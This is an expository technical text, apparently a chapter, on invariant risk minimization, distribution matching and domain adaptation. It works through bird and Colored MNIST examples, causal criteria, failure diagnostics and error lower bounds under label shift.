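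An attribute with more than two values can pass stable label prediction even when its frequency changes. Suppose the background is water, shoreline or land, and waterbirds make up 95%, 50% and 5% of the birds over each. These backgrounds occur in proportions of 40%, 20% and 40% at one reserve and 30%, 40% and 30% at another. Half the birds are waterbirds at both reserves, and each background predicts the bird equally well at both, so the background passes stable label prediction. It fails the other two criteria because the shoreline is twice as common at the second reserve, both overall and among waterbirds.

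### When the association varies

On the two-bit version of Colored MNIST, IRMv1 can favour shape over colour. A colour-only predictor fitted to both training environments assigns 85% probability to the label that colour indicates. This is too low for one environment and too high for the other, and with logarithmic loss the two penalties add up to about $0.015\lambda$. A shape-only predictor has zero penalty. The label losses, summed over the two environments, are 0.845 for colour and 1.125 for shape, so the shape-only predictor has the lower objective once $\lambda$ exceeds about 19. Under marginal matching, no value of $\lambda$ would give it the lower objective.

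Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, tested IRMv1 on text. In one experiment they inserted artificial tokens into Amazon book reviews that readers had rated helpful or unhelpful. The tokens agreed with the label in 70% of reviews in one training environment and 90% in the other, and they always indicated the wrong label in the test. ERM classified 11.7% of the test reviews correctly and IRMv1 67.2%. On data like the training data, IRMv1 was less accurate than ERM, at 75.8% against 81.4%. Across nine combinations of dataset and type of spurious association, IRMv1's gain on the reversed test ranged from 6.9 to 58.1 percentage points.

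They also used a naturally occurring correlation, between gender and profession in a collection of biographies. For each pair of professions, they resampled the biographies so that gender matched the profession's typical gender 99% of the time in one environment and 80% in the other, then reversed the correlation in the test. Over ten pairs, mean accuracy rose from 43% with ERM to 79% with IRMv1. However, IRMv1 reached only 47% when distinguishing attorneys from paralegals, which is worse than guessing.

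Grunenwald and colleagues built the environments for these tests so that the association would vary, which favoured IRM. They also trained only a linear layer on top of a fixed language model, and acknowledge that a fully trainable network may behave differently.

Even if a matching criterion rejects colour in principle, a network trained with it may still use colour. Nguyen and colleagues ran IRM on Colored MNIST and measured a test accuracy of 16.5%, against 17.2% for ERM. They chose the training settings using held-out data from the training environments, where colour helps. This may explain the poor result, because it favours settings that leave colour in place. In all nine of Grunenwald and colleagues' comparisons, IRMv1 was less accurate than ERM on data like the training data, so choosing a method by that accuracy would have favoured ERM.

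The number of environments matters too. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (2020) analyses a linear model in which the spurious features have $d_e$ dimensions. IRM recovers the best invariant predictor if there are more than $d_e$ training environments, and otherwise its solution relies on features that are not invariant. With too few environments, a predictor that uses only spurious features can have a lower training loss than the best invariant one. Kamath and colleagues show that IRM with a linear classifier can miss the truly invariant predictor even with infinitely many environments and unlimited data.

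### When the association is constant

The middle row of the table applies to the bird photographs if the background matches the bird 95% of the time at both reserves. In that case, the background rule satisfies all three criteria, although its accuracy is 95% on average and 0% on the worst group.

A different penalty would not help, because the joint distribution of background and label is identical at the two reserves. Any quantity calculated from that distribution is also identical, so a method that looks for differences between the reserves cannot detect the background. If the network also encodes a feature that varies between them, such as the bluish tint, it can satisfy the penalty by dropping only that feature.

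No method can tell from these training data alone which of two constant associations will break. Suppose the bill indicates the right kind of bird in 90% of the photographs at each reserve and the background does so in 95%. At a third reserve, the background association might be reversed while the bill association holds, or the bill association might be reversed while the background association holds. The training photographs are the same in either case, so a method that uses only those photographs produces the same classifier. A person would expect the background to be the unreliable cue, but only because they know about birds, not because they compared the reserves.

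Adding reserves helps only if the association varies among them. Dividing the existing photographs into different environments could also create variation, but this requires a rule for dividing them.

Grunenwald and colleagues varied the difference in association between environments. For two of their three types of association, they kept the average agreement between the spurious feature and the label at 85% and changed the gap between the two environments. With no gap, the environments are statistically identical and IRM reduces to ERM. At the minimum of the average loss, rescaling the scores cannot lower that loss. When the environments are identical, rescaling cannot lower the loss in either one, so the IRMv1 penalty is already zero at ERM's solution. Even a small gap was often enough for IRMv1 to start discarding the spurious feature, and its accuracy on the reversed test tended to rise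 as the gap widened.

Wu and colleagues argue that features which are conditionally invariant across varied sources are likely to remain so in the target. This is reasonable when the sources vary in the ways that matter in the target, but two reserves can differ in light, season and camera while the background matches the bird 95% of the time in both. If the background matches the bird only 10% of the time at a third reserve, its correlation with the label falls from 0.9 to −0.8. Wu and colleagues call this a label-flipping feature, one whose correlation with the label has opposite signs in the source and the target.

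When core and spurious features both have a constant association with the label, an added assumption about core features can distinguish them. Nguyen and colleagues assume that knowing the label leaves less uncertainty about the core feature than about the spurious one, and they penalize the remaining uncertainty. On a ten-class version of Colored MNIST, this raised test accuracy from 61.5% with IRM alone to 85.7%.

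But the assumption fails for the small, blurred birds. The background leaves less uncertainty than the bill (0.199 versus 0.325 in natural-log units), so the penalty would favour the background. The assumption also fails on two-class Colored MNIST, where colour is more predictive than shape, and the method scored 17.5% there.

### Wang and Veitch's causal account

The three criteria can disagree, so we have to decide which one a core feature should satisfy. Wang and Veitch base the choice on what causes what in the data. Their main example is a system that screens photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy, a disease that damages the retina's blood vessels. The system's performance differed between the 11 clinics in Thailand where it ran. Possible reasons included room lighting, worn cameras and inconsistent use of pupil-widening eye drops.

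They call a variable $Z$ a spurious factor of variation if it affects the input, does not affect the label, and is nevertheless associated with the label. Lighting would qualify if staff more often left the light on for patients with poor eyesight. Let $X(z)$ be the photograph that the camera would have taken if the lighting had been set to $z$ and nothing else had changed. A feature $g$ is counterfactually invariant if

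$$g(X(z))=g(X(z'))\quad\text{for all } z,z'.$$

For example, a correct count of the damaged vessels would be the same with the light on or off. This condition applies to each photograph, whereas the three matching criteria compare distributions.

Wang and Veitch trace the association between $Z$ and $Y$ to an unobserved common cause $U$. They assume that environments differ only in the distribution of $U$, while all causal relationships stay the same:

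$$P_e(X,Y)=\int P_0(X,Y\mid U)\,P_e(U)\,dU.$$

They prove that every set of environments with this property has one of three causal structures, and that in each structure a counterfactually invariant representation must satisfy a particular criterion.

In **anti-causal problems**, the label causes the informative part of the input, as retinopathy causes visible damage to blood vessels. The disease may be more common at one clinic than at another, but among patients who have it, the damage has the same distribution everywhere. A counterfactually invariant representation therefore satisfies class-conditional matching. Wang and Veitch conclude that this criterion would help reduce the retinopathy system's sensitivity to the spurious factors, but the other two would not.

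In **confounded-outcome problems**, the informative part of the input causes the label, and $U$ also affects the label. In their example, the input is a product review's text, the label is whether a reader marked it as helpful, and the environments are product types. Upbeat people may write more cheerful reviews and also mark reviews as helpful more readily. The part of the text that does not depend on the writer's mood has the same distribution across product types, so an invariant representation satisfies marginal matching.

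Informativeness need not satisfy class-conditional matching, even if book and electronics reviews are equally informative overall. If book readers are more generous than electronics readers, the book reviews they mark as helpful may be less informative on average than the electronics reviews marked as helpful.

In **confounded-descendant problems**, the informative part of the input again causes the label, but $U$ affects the label only through that part. Wang and Veitch give the example of a hospital predicting a disease from many medical tests, some reflecting its causes and others its effects. The causes may be more common at one hospital than at another. Once they are known, knowing the hospital doesn't help predict the disease, so an invariant representation satisfies stable label prediction.

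IRM fits this last structure. Wang and Veitch show that it also suits anti-causal problems after reweighting the examples so that each label is equally frequent in every environment. Colored MNIST has balanced labels, and its simplified two-bit version is compatible with either structure, so both versions of IRM work on it.

### Passing the right test is not enough

By the theorem, a counterfactually invariant representation satisfies the criterion for its structure, but a representation can satisfy the criterion without being counterfactually invariant. The clearest example is the constant association. Suppose retinopathy is equally common at every training clinic, and how often staff leave the light on depends on whether the patient has the disease but not on the clinic. A feature that records only the lighting then passes all three tests, even though switching the light on or off changes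 the feature for every patient.

The gap would remain even if the lighting were recorded and used in place of the environment label. Suppose half the photographs taken in bright rooms, and half of those taken in dark rooms, show left eyes. A feature identifies the eye correctly in dark rooms but swaps left and right in bright ones. It outputs "left" for half the photographs under either lighting, so its distribution does not depend on the lighting, even though changing the lighting in any photograph would change the output. In *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021) regard this gap as a basic limit of observational data, which contain only one version of each photograph.

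Wang and Veitch warn that choosing the wrong criterion may make a model depend more on the spurious factor than using none. This happens in the two-bit version of Colored MNIST. With labels coded as plus and minus one, changing the colour but not the shape moves the ERM predictor's output by 1.20. With the colour-only representation that exact marginal matching selects, the same change moves the output by 1.40.

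Veitch and colleagues observed a similar effect in a trained language model. They used Amazon reviews to predict whether a product had the category tag "Clothing", an anti-causal problem because the type of product affects the text. They swapped positive and negative adjectives in the reviews and measured how much the predictions changed. Training with a marginal matching penalty made the model more sensitive to the swaps, while a class-conditional penalty made it less sensitive. When they predicted whether readers found a review helpful, a confounded-outcome problem, the marginal penalty reduced sensitivity.

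The wrong penalty did not always make things worse. Another anti-causal test used altered spellings of "the" and "a" as a spurious signal. Reversing that signal changed the predicted label for 1.4% of reviews under the class-conditional penalty and 2.8% under the best marginal penalty. But marginal penalties strong enough to make the model insensitive to the signal also greatly reduced its accuracy.

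These experiments are only indirect evidence about matching across environments. Veitch and colleagues knew the spurious attribute's value for every training example, and their penalty compared examples with different values within a single environment. Their penalty could therefore act on an association that did not vary between environments, which a method with only environment labels cannot do.

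## How a network can make a differing attribute match

A spurious attribute can pass every matching test even if its values are completely different in each environment, because the penalty compares learned features and a network can transform the attribute until those features match. Suppose waterbirds appear over lakes and landbirds over forest at one reserve, while waterbirds appear over marsh and landbirds over heath at another. The background identifies the reserve without error. But a feature that is 1 for lake or marsh and 0 for forest or heath has the same distribution at both reserves, provided waterbirds are equally common there. Equal attribute distributions are therefore sufficient but not necessary for a spurious attribute to remain after matching.

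### Two maps that match equally well

A one-dimensional example from Zhao and colleagues shows how much freedom the feature extractor has. Source inputs lie between −1 and 0, and target inputs lie between 1 and 2. A map that adds 1 to source inputs and subtracts 1 from target inputs makes both sets uniform on $(0,1)$. But label 1 is then in the upper half of the interval for the source and the lower half for the target, so every classifier's error rates in the two environments add up to 1.

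The map has to treat inputs from the two environments differently to remove the difference between them from its output. It can do this because the sign of $x$ shows which environment an input came from. The penalty does not prevent this because it depends only on the extractor's output, not on how the extractor computes it.

A different map matches the environments just as well. If the extractor still adds 1 to source inputs but sends each target input to $2-x$, both sets are again uniform on $(0,1)$. Label 1 is now in the upper half for both, so one classifier can label every input in both environments correctly. The shift and the reflection both allow zero source error and give zero divergence. Only the target labels, which are unavailable during training, distinguish them.

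Zhao and colleagues also prove an error bound that makes the damage visible. In place of the joint error $\beta$, it uses the rate at which the source and target labelling rules disagree, averaged over whichever environment gives the smaller figure. That rate is ½ for the original inputs and 1 after the shift. After the reflection it would be 0. (Their lower bound on the combined error, which depends on a difference in label frequencies, is 0 in this example and gives no warning.)

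### What decides which classes end up together

Shu, Bui and colleagues (2018) state in *A DIRT-T Approach to Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* that matching feature distributions is a weak constraint when the source and target have no inputs in common and the extractor is flexible enough. The extractor can then apply arbitrary transformations to the target until the distributions agree. With ten equally common digits, for example, it could match the environments exactly by pairing target digits one-to-one with source digits in any order and giving each pair the same features. Only one of the 3,628,800 possible pairings matches every digit to itself.

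Real networks do much better than choosing among these pairings at random. In *On the inductive biases of deep domain adaptation*, Siry, Hémadou and colleagues (2021) attribute this to the starting weights, the architecture and the training data, which can put most target examples near source examples of the same class before any matching takes place. To measure this, they trained networks on the source alone and gave each target image the majority label of its 50 nearest source images in feature space. With a network pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, this method labelled 84% of MNIST digits correctly when the source was photographed house numbers, but only 23% of house numbers correctly when the source was MNIST.

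DANN's results followed the same pattern. Its features paired the digits sensibly when the source was house numbers, but produced what Siry and colleagues call a degenerate alignment when the source was MNIST. Randomizing the colours of the MNIST digits and their backgrounds raised DANN's accuracy on house numbers from 15% to 60%. The matching objective was the same in both runs, so the gain came from training images that already resembled the target more closely.

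Pretrained weights that help on one task can hurt on another. Siry and colleagues built a task in which the label was the position of one grey pixel in a photograph. In the source, the object in the photograph always indicated the same label as the pixel, while in the target the two were unrelated. Without matching, a network with random starting weights learned to use the pixel and reached 95% accuracy on the target. Pretraining made the object more salient and lowered accuracy.

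### Colours recoded as digits

Galstyan, Harutyunyan and colleagues (2021), in *Failure Modes of Domain Generalization Algorithms*, tested several methods on a version of Colored MNIST that encourages recoding. Each environment has three digits and three random colours of its own, one for each digit, whereas in the version by Arjovsky and colleagues, red and green appear in every environment. A "colour" is a list of 50 numbers, so each image has 50 channels instead of the usual three. There are five environments of about 1,200 images each: three for training, one for validation and one for testing. The network had two convolutional layers and a linear classifier, and training lasted ten passes through the data.

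Colour predicts the digit perfectly in every training environment, although no colour occurs in more than one of them. Let $Z$ be the digit that a colour stands for in its own environment. A network that computes $Z$ from the nine training colours satisfies all three criteria from the previous section:

- **Marginal matching:** $Z$ always equals the label, and the labels are equally frequent in every environment, so $Z$ has the same distribution everywhere.
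- **Class-conditional matching:** within each class, $Z$ takes a single value, which is the same in every environment.
- **Stable label prediction:** each value of $Z$ gives one label with certainty, in every environment.

The label loss can also be as close to zero as desired. A larger $\lambda$ does not raise this solution's loss, because every penalty is already zero. But the code covers only nine colours, and nothing in training determines which digit a tenth colour should stand for.

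All the methods that Galstyan and colleagues tested reached invariance on the training environments, including ERM, which has no matching penalty. This can happen because, if label frequencies are the same in every environment, a perfect classifier's predictions also have the same distribution in each one. Features that carry only the prediction then match automatically.

The unseen environment remained easy to tell apart from the training ones, and the error there was usually above 0.8, compared with about 0.67 for guessing among three digits. A network that relies on colour can by chance do worse than guessing, because each new colour makes it right or wrong about a whole digit at once. If each of three new colours is equally likely to make the network predict any of the three digits, it will get all three wrong with probability $(2/3)^3$, or about 30%. Because the validation environment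 contains only three colours, an error above 0.8 is good evidence that the networks relied on colour but a poor estimate of their error across many new environments.

IRM has the same weakness on data of this kind. In *Robust Classification under Class-Dependent Domain Shift*, Galstyan, Khachatrian and colleagues (2020) gave each digit two colours of its own, in a 60:40 ratio in one environment and 40:60 in the other. IRM did no better than ERM, although a classifier trained on greyscale images worked perfectly. The colour frequencies changed between environments, but each colour still appeared on only one digit, so requiring stable label prediction did not rule out using colour.

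More varied training environments would make the code harder to sustain. *Unsupervised Representation Learning* (2025) argues that we can expect a model to work in a new environment only if its training environments were varied enough to represent the possible ones. It gives the example of images whose blue channel is always zero in training. Nine colours span at most nine of the 50 dimensions in Galstyan and colleagues' data, so a new colour will usually have components that were absent from training.

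*Understanding the Role of Invariance in Transfer Learning* (2024) reports that models trained to be invariant to specific transformations kept a significant degree of that invariance on other distributions. Their training specified which changes to ignore, whereas matching only requires the feature distributions to agree, and a network can meet that requirement with a lookup from colours to digits.

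### Why one penalty succeeded

One method, ERM+HSIC, was an exception to this pattern. It adds a penalty based on the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion, a kernel measure of how strongly two variables depend on each other. The criterion equals the squared MMD between the variables' joint distribution and the distribution they would have if they were independent. Galstyan and colleagues found that as the penalty's weight approached 1, the features matched across unseen environments as well as training ones, and the error on unseen data fell to 0.09.

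The form of the penalty cannot fully explain this. Under the 2020 formulation, the representation should contain no information about the spurious variable beyond what the label provides. The colour-to-digit code meets that condition because it adds no information once the label is known.

The training error was also 0.09, although the colours would have allowed perfect accuracy. With logarithmic loss, each misclassified image has a loss of at least 0.69, so an error of 0.09 means an average label loss of at least 0.06. An exact colour code would have a lower label loss and no penalty. Training therefore stopped at a solution that did not minimise its objective, and the reason must be how the network reached that solution or what it could represent.

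The 2020 experiments support an explanation based on the order of learning. In the first phase of training with the penalty, the network classified digits with up to 95% accuracy in familiar colours, in new colours, and in familiar colours reassigned to different digits. Later it began to overfit to the training colours, and accuracy rose to 100% on familiar colours but fell in the other two cases. A stronger penalty or a lower learning rate prolonged the first phase, and at the strongest settings overfitting did not begin within 100 passes through the data.

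A plausible reason is that a partly learned colour code still differs between environments, so the intermediate steps raise the penalty even though the finished code would not. Shape looks much the same in every environment from the start, so learning it raises the penalty less. The later experiments lasted only ten passes and may have ended in the first phase.

Alternatively, the small network may have been unable to recode the colours exactly. A kernel penalty can detect nonlinear traces of the environment that a linear test misses, and these traces may have increased the penalty for using colour. Galstyan and colleagues also trained a series of larger networks with the penalty weight at 1. These fitted the training data better but matched less well on unseen environments. Either explanation fits this result, since a larger network could learn the code sooner or represent it more exactly.

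If the order of learning is responsible, success depends on stopping training at the right time. In the 2020 study, choosing the model with the highest accuracy on familiar colours gave 100% on those colours, 80% on new colours and 34% on reassigned colours. Choosing by accuracy on new colours gave about 96% on all three. Selecting the model this way requires labelled images in colours that the training environments lack.

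### Splitting the error into four parts

To find out where a model fails, Galstyan and colleagues keep its feature extractor fixed and compare the errors of different linear classifiers on the features.

| Symbol | Linear classifier | Where they measure its error |
|---|---|---|
| $e_0'$ | The one from training | Training environments |
| $e_1'$ | The best one for the unseen environments alone | Unseen environments |
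| $e_2'$ | The best one for training and unseen environments together | Unseen environments |
| $e_3'$ | The one from training | Unseen environments |

The final error $e_3'$ is then a sum:

$$e_3'=\underbrace{e_0'}_{\text{underfitting}}+\underbrace{(e_1'-e_0')}_{\text{inseparability}}+\underbrace{(e_2'-e_1')}_{\text{misalignment}}+\underbrace{(e_3'-e_2')}_{\text{classifier non-invariance}}.$$

Inseparability means that no linear classifier could sort the new features well. Misalignment means that some linear classifier could, but none that also works on the training features. Classifier non-invariance means that a single classifier could work on both, but training did not find it.

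They measure matching in a similar way, by training a linear classifier to predict the environment and subtracting the accuracy of guessing from the classifier's accuracy. They calculate this difference for the training environments alone ($d_0'$), for training and unseen environments together ($d_1'$), and for training and unseen environments together within each class ($d_2'$). Zero means the classifier does no better than guessing.

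Under these definitions, a classifier that makes no errors in training is guaranteed to make none in unseen environments if the features have the same distribution within each class across training and unseen environments. This is because the new features of each class are distributed like features that the classifier already classifies correctly. But a training penalty can enforce the match only among the training environments, and the colour code satisfies it there.

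For the methods that failed on the coloured digits, almost all of the error came from misalignment and classifier non-invariance, while underfitting and inseparability were close to zero. Inseparability could be low even if these networks had not kept shape information, because each unseen environment also has one colour per digit, and a new linear classifier could predict the label from the new colours.

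### Poor features on unseen hospitals

Galstyan and colleagues found a different pattern on Camelyon17, a collection of 450,000 small images of lymph node tissue from five hospitals. Each image is labelled by whether it contains tumour tissue, and the share of images with tumour tissue is the same at every hospital. Three hospitals supplied the training data, one the validation data and one the test data.

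Here the unseen validation hospital was about as hard to distinguish from the training hospitals as they were from one another, so its features also matched overall. But the degree of matching did not correlate with the error on unseen data. For the models that performed well, the largest part of that error was inseparability, meaning that even a linear classifier fitted to that hospital's own labels would have made many mistakes.

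Most methods, including plain ERM, increased invariance after the first few passes through the data. Once the features became hard to tell apart, inseparability varied widely during training and between random seeds. Three CORAL runs that differed only in their seed all ended with better matching but not better accuracy.

To see whether better features would help, Galstyan and colleagues took a network pretrained on ImageNet without labels, kept its features fixed and trained only a linear classifier. Although the hospitals were easy to tell apart in these features, ERM's error on the test hospital fell from 0.287 to 0.077. Its error on the validation hospital fell much less, from 0.164 to 0.138, but removing weight decay lowered it further to 0.097. IRM did slightly worse than ERM on the same frozen features, with errors of 0.081 on the test hospital and 0.147 on the validation hospital.

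These results show that a model can be accurate at a new hospital without matched features, but they do not show that matching caused the poor accuracy. The two ERM models differed in architecture and pretraining as well as in whether their features were frozen, and neither had a matching penalty. Galstyan and colleagues describe the causal link between invariance and poor features as unclear. A fairer test would use the same pretrained network in both cases and vary only whether training could change the features.

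When a matching method does badly on a benchmark, it may have kept a spurious attribute, but it is still a serious possibility that its features simply work less well on new images. These two problems have different remedies. Darbinyan, Harutyunyan and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying and Disentangling Spurious Features in Pretrained Image Representations*, trained a linear classifier on frozen ImageNet features for photographs of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds. It was right for 83% of the images overall but only 60% in the worst group. Training on equal numbers of land and water backgrounds raised the worst-group figure to about 83% with the same features. Freezing had preserved information about both the birds and the backgrounds, and the first classifier had used the background information.

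### How to tell the failures apart

The measurements look different when the cause is a matched attribute. In the two-bit version of Colored MNIST from earlier, a classifier on top of a network that keeps only colour has a training error of 0.15. In the test environment, the best classifier would reverse the colour rule, with an error of 0.10, but the best common classifier would still follow the rule, with an error of 0.90. Almost all of the final error is therefore misalignment. The features are indistinguishable across all three environments, so $d_1'=0$. Within a class, however, a classifier could identify the environment with 60% accuracy, compared with 33% for guessing, so $d_2'\approx0.27$.

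| Cause of failure | New features compared with training features | Informative test on the unseen environment |
|---|---|---|
| Matched attribute | Similar overall, different within classes | A probe fitted in training can still read the attribute |
| Recoded attribute | Usually different overall | Predictions change when the attribute takes familiar values |
| Poor features | Can be similar overall | Even a new label probe makes many errors |

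A probe is a simple classifier trained on frozen features to find out what information they contain. These signatures are clearest when each network has only one problem. A network that keeps several features, or combines a recoded colour with a poor encoding of shape, will give a mixed result.

The label probe should also use equal numbers of examples from every group. If waterbirds still appear mostly over water in the new environment, the probe can predict the label from the background. If the background is unrelated to the bird and the network has discarded information about the bill, the probe will fail even though the features still describe the background well. A separate probe should therefore test for the attribute. High accuracy for the attribute and near-chance accuracy for the label would suggest that a spurious feature has displaced the core one.

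A probe can show that information is present, but the classifier may not use it. Changing the attribute tests directly whether it does. The 2020 study by Galstyan and colleagues did this by reassigning colours so that any classifier that follows colour makes systematic errors. Showing the same images in entirely new colours tests whether the network has learned to ignore colour or only to translate the colours it knows. The equivalent for a hospital dataset would be to alter a suspected cue, such as the tissue's colour, without otherwise changing the tissue. If the predictions stay the same and a balanced label probe still fails, poor features are the more likely explanation.

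## What matching removes when label frequencies differ

Colour and background passed marginal matching in the earlier examples because their distributions were the same in every environment. The matching penalty can also push the network to drop a good core feature when label frequencies differ between environments, because the feature is more common where its label is more common.

Suppose the photographs are now sharp enough to identify every bird by its bill, and waterbirds make up 30% of the birds at one reserve and 70% at another. A feature that records a waterbird's bill is then present in 30% of the photographs at the first reserve and 70% at the second. A domain classifier that predicts "second reserve" when the feature is present and "first reserve" when it is absent is right 70% of the time.

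Blurring the feature a little does not produce an exact match. Let $Z$ be any representation computed from the bill alone. At each reserve, the distribution of $Z$ is a mixture of its waterbird and landbird distributions, in proportions 30:70 at the first reserve and 70:30 at the second. The two mixtures are equal only if $Z$ has the same distribution for waterbirds and landbirds, in which case it carries no information about which of the two a bird is.

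### A lower bound on the error

In *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, Zhao and Gordon (2019) give a short proof of the minimum error under exact matching when there are two classes. Their proof is about groups of people rather than environments. It assumes demographic parity, a fairness condition that requires a classifier to give positive predictions at the same rate in every group. Any classifier that uses exactly matched features meets this condition, so the same proof applies to environments.

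In environment $e$, let $p_e$ be the share of examples with label 1, $q_e$ the share that the classifier labels 1, and $\varepsilon_e$ its error rate. Each wrong prediction changes the number of predicted positives by one, so $|p_e-q_e|\le\varepsilon_e$. Therefore

$$|p_1-p_2|\;\le\;|p_1-q_1|+|q_1-q_2|+|q_2-p_2|\;\le\;\varepsilon_1+|q_1-q_2|+\varepsilon_2 .$$

Exact matching makes $q_1=q_2$, which leaves

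$$\varepsilon_1+\varepsilon_2\;\ge\;|p_1-p_2| .$$

At least one environment must therefore have an error rate of at least half the difference in label frequency. The proof assumes only that the same classifier runs on the features in both environments, so a larger network, more data or clearer images cannot lower the bound. If the match is only approximate, the bound on the sum of the two error rates falls by the remaining difference in prediction rates, $|q_1-q_2|$.

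In domain adaptation, training reduces the source error, so most of the unavoidable error occurs on the target. If waterbirds make up 30% of the source and 70% of the target, a model with exactly matched feature distributions and no source error would have a target error of at least 40%.

### A perfect feature that matching forbids

To show that the bound is tight, Zhao and Gordon use an extreme case in which every member of one group has label 1 and every member of the other has label 0. A constant prediction is then always right in one group and always wrong in the other. A spurious attribute can also meet the bound exactly in a less extreme case. The figures below are calculated for the two reserves, not measured in an experiment.

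The bill still identifies every bird. Half the photographs at each reserve have water in the background, and the background agrees with the bird in 80% of them. These percentages determine the size of every group:

| Group | First reserve, per 100 photographs | Second reserve, per 100 photographs | Background rule |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Waterbirds over water | 30 | 50 | right |
| Waterbirds over land | 0 | 20 | wrong |
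| Landbirds over water | 20 | 0 | wrong |
| Landbirds over land | 50 | 30 | right |

Exact marginal matching rules out the bill, even though a classifier that uses it makes no errors, because its frequency is 30% at one reserve and 70% at the other. Matching allows the background, which has a frequency of 50% at both. The background rule has an error rate of 0.2 at each reserve. The total of 0.4 equals the difference in label frequency between the reserves, which is the lowest total any classifier on exactly matched features can have.

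The background can meet the bound because its errors go in opposite directions at the two reserves. At the first, the rule labels 20 landbirds as waterbirds, which raises the rate of waterbird predictions from 30% to 50%. At the second, it labels 20 waterbirds as landbirds, which lowers the rate from 70% to 50%. A representation of the bill alone cannot do this because the bill looks the same at both reserves, and the error rates of its best matched version add up to 1. Under exact matching, the background is therefore the better feature, even though it is spurious.

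Whether DANN's objective is lower for the bill or the background depends on the penalty's weight, $\lambda$. With labelled photographs from both reserves in equal numbers, the bill has a label loss of zero and a penalty of about $0.165\lambda$ in natural-log units, while the background has a label loss of 0.500 and no penalty. The bill therefore has the lower objective until $\lambda$ reaches about 3, well above the maximum of 1 in Ganin and colleagues' image experiments. If the core feature were less reliable or the label frequencies differed more, the background would have the lower objective at a smaller $\lambda$.

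### The information-theoretic bound and the digit experiments

Zhao and colleagues prove a related bound in terms of the Jensen–Shannon divergence, the quantity that DANN reduces. Let $d_{\mathrm{JS}}$ be the square root of that divergence, calculated with base-2 logarithms so that it lies between 0 and 1. Write $d_Y$ for the distance between the source and target label distributions and $d_Z$ for the distance between the feature distributions. If $d_Y\ge d_Z$, then

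$$\varepsilon_S+\varepsilon_T\;\ge\;\tfrac12\,(d_Y-d_Z)^2 .$$

The theorem assumes two classes, a label fully determined by the input, and one classifier for both environments. The proof again goes from source labels to source predictions, then to target predictions, then to target labels. The first and last distances are at most $\sqrt{\varepsilon_S}$ and $\sqrt{\varepsilon_T}$. The middle one is at most $d_Z$, because computing predictions from features cannot make the environments easier to tell apart. So $d_Y-d_Z\le\sqrt{\varepsilon_S}+\sqrt{\varepsilon_T}\le\sqrt{2(\varepsilon_S+\varepsilon_T)}$, and squaring gives the theorem. The theorem also holds when the source and target have separate feature extractors, so giving each reserve its own extractor does not avoid the problem.

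The bound is loose, as Zhao and colleagues acknowledge. For label frequencies of 30% and 70% with exact matching, it guarantees that the errors sum to at least 0.059, while the elementary bound guarantees at least 0.4. With two classes and exact matching, it is never more than half the elementary bound.

Zhao and colleagues tested for the effect by training DANN on four pairings of three digit datasets: MNIST, USPS (also handwritten digits) and photographed house numbers. Accuracy on the target rose rapidly for fewer than ten iterations, then gradually fell, while accuracy on the source training data kept rising. They attribute the fall to matching features across environments with different label frequencies.

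Those first experiments support the explanation only weakly. *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (Tachet des Combes, Wang and colleagues, 2020) reports a divergence of 0.0066 between the MNIST and USPS label distributions. At that value, the information-theoretic lower bound on total error is less than one percentage point. The elementary argument extends to ten classes and gives a stronger bound, but adversarial training can deteriorate for other reasons, and the experiments included no comparison with equal label frequencies.

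Zhao and colleagues made the difference in frequencies much larger in two further experiments. In one, they removed 70% of the MNIST digits from 0 to 4 and used all of USPS as the target. In the other, they kept only zeros and ones and removed 70% of the MNIST zeros. The decline was stronger in both, and much larger than the variation among five runs. If the digits had been equally common before the removal, exact matching would make the two error rates add up to at least 0.27 in each experiment.

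### Correcting the label frequencies

Tachet des Combes and colleagues, who include three of the researchers behind the lower bound, keep the idea of matching but change what training compares. They look for a representation $Z$ that satisfies

$$P_S(Z\mid Y=y)=P_T(Z\mid Y=y)\quad\text{for every label } y .$$

They call this condition generalized label shift. Ordinary label shift, as they define it, requires the inputs to have the same distribution within each class, which fails when the source contains computer renderings and the target contains photographs. Generalized label shift requires only the features to have the same distribution within each class. This is class-conditional matching between source and target, so a perfect core feature can satisfy it whatever the label frequencies are.

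If the condition holds, the source and target errors of any classifier on those features add up to at most twice its highest class error rate on the source. The two errors can still differ. For example, a classifier that misclassifies 10% of waterbirds and no landbirds has an error of 3% where waterbirds make up 30% of the birds and 7% where they make up 70%. *When Invariant Representation Learning Meets Label Shift* (2024) makes the same point about class-conditional matching, and adds that class-conditional and marginal matching cannot both hold under label shift. With two classes, the only exceptions are features that carry no information about the label.

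The target has no labels, so training cannot compare the classes directly. Tachet des Combes and colleagues instead give each source example the weight

$$w_y=\frac{P_T(Y=y)}{P_S(Y=y)}$$

and match the target features to the weighted source features. With the first reserve as the source, a waterbird gets a weight of 7/3 and a landbird 3/7. The bill's weighted frequency in the source is then 70%, as in the target, and the penalty for using it disappears.

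They estimate the weights from the classifier's own predictions. Let $C_{y,y'}$ be the share of source examples with true label $y'$ and predicted label $y$, and let $\mu_y$ be the share of target examples with predicted label $y$. Under generalized label shift, $\mu=Cw$, which can be solved for the weights $w$. Because a direct solution can be unstable, they find the best-fitting non-negative weights, update them during training, and average each update with the previous weights.

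They tested the method on 21 standard adaptation tasks, then repeated the tasks after discarding 70% of the source examples in half the classes. The table gives average target accuracy in per cent. Visda has synthetic renderings as its source and real images as its target, Office-31 is the collection of office objects that Sun and Saenko used, and Office-Home has 65 kinds of object in four visual styles.

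| Dataset | No adaptation, original | DANN, original | Reweighted, original | No adaptation, reduced | DANN, reduced | Reweighted, reduced |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Digits | 77.2 | 93.2 | 94.9 | 75.7 | 83.2 | 92.5 |
| Visda | 48.4 | 61.9 | 63.5 | 49.0 | 52.9 | 60.2 |
| Office-31 | 77.8 | 82.7 | 83.9 | 75.7 | 76.2 | 82.6 |
| Office-Home | 56.4 | 59.6 | 62.3 | 51.3 | 51.8 | 57.6 |

On the reduced office datasets, DANN was barely better than no adaptation, and reweighting recovered most of the lost accuracy. On 100 other digit tasks with varying label frequencies, the reweighted version beat DANN every time, and its advantage tended to grow with the difference in frequencies. These results are the best test accuracies reached during training, so all the methods benefited from target labels that a user would not have. Reporting the best accuracy also hides the fact that DANN's accuracy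 fell later in training.

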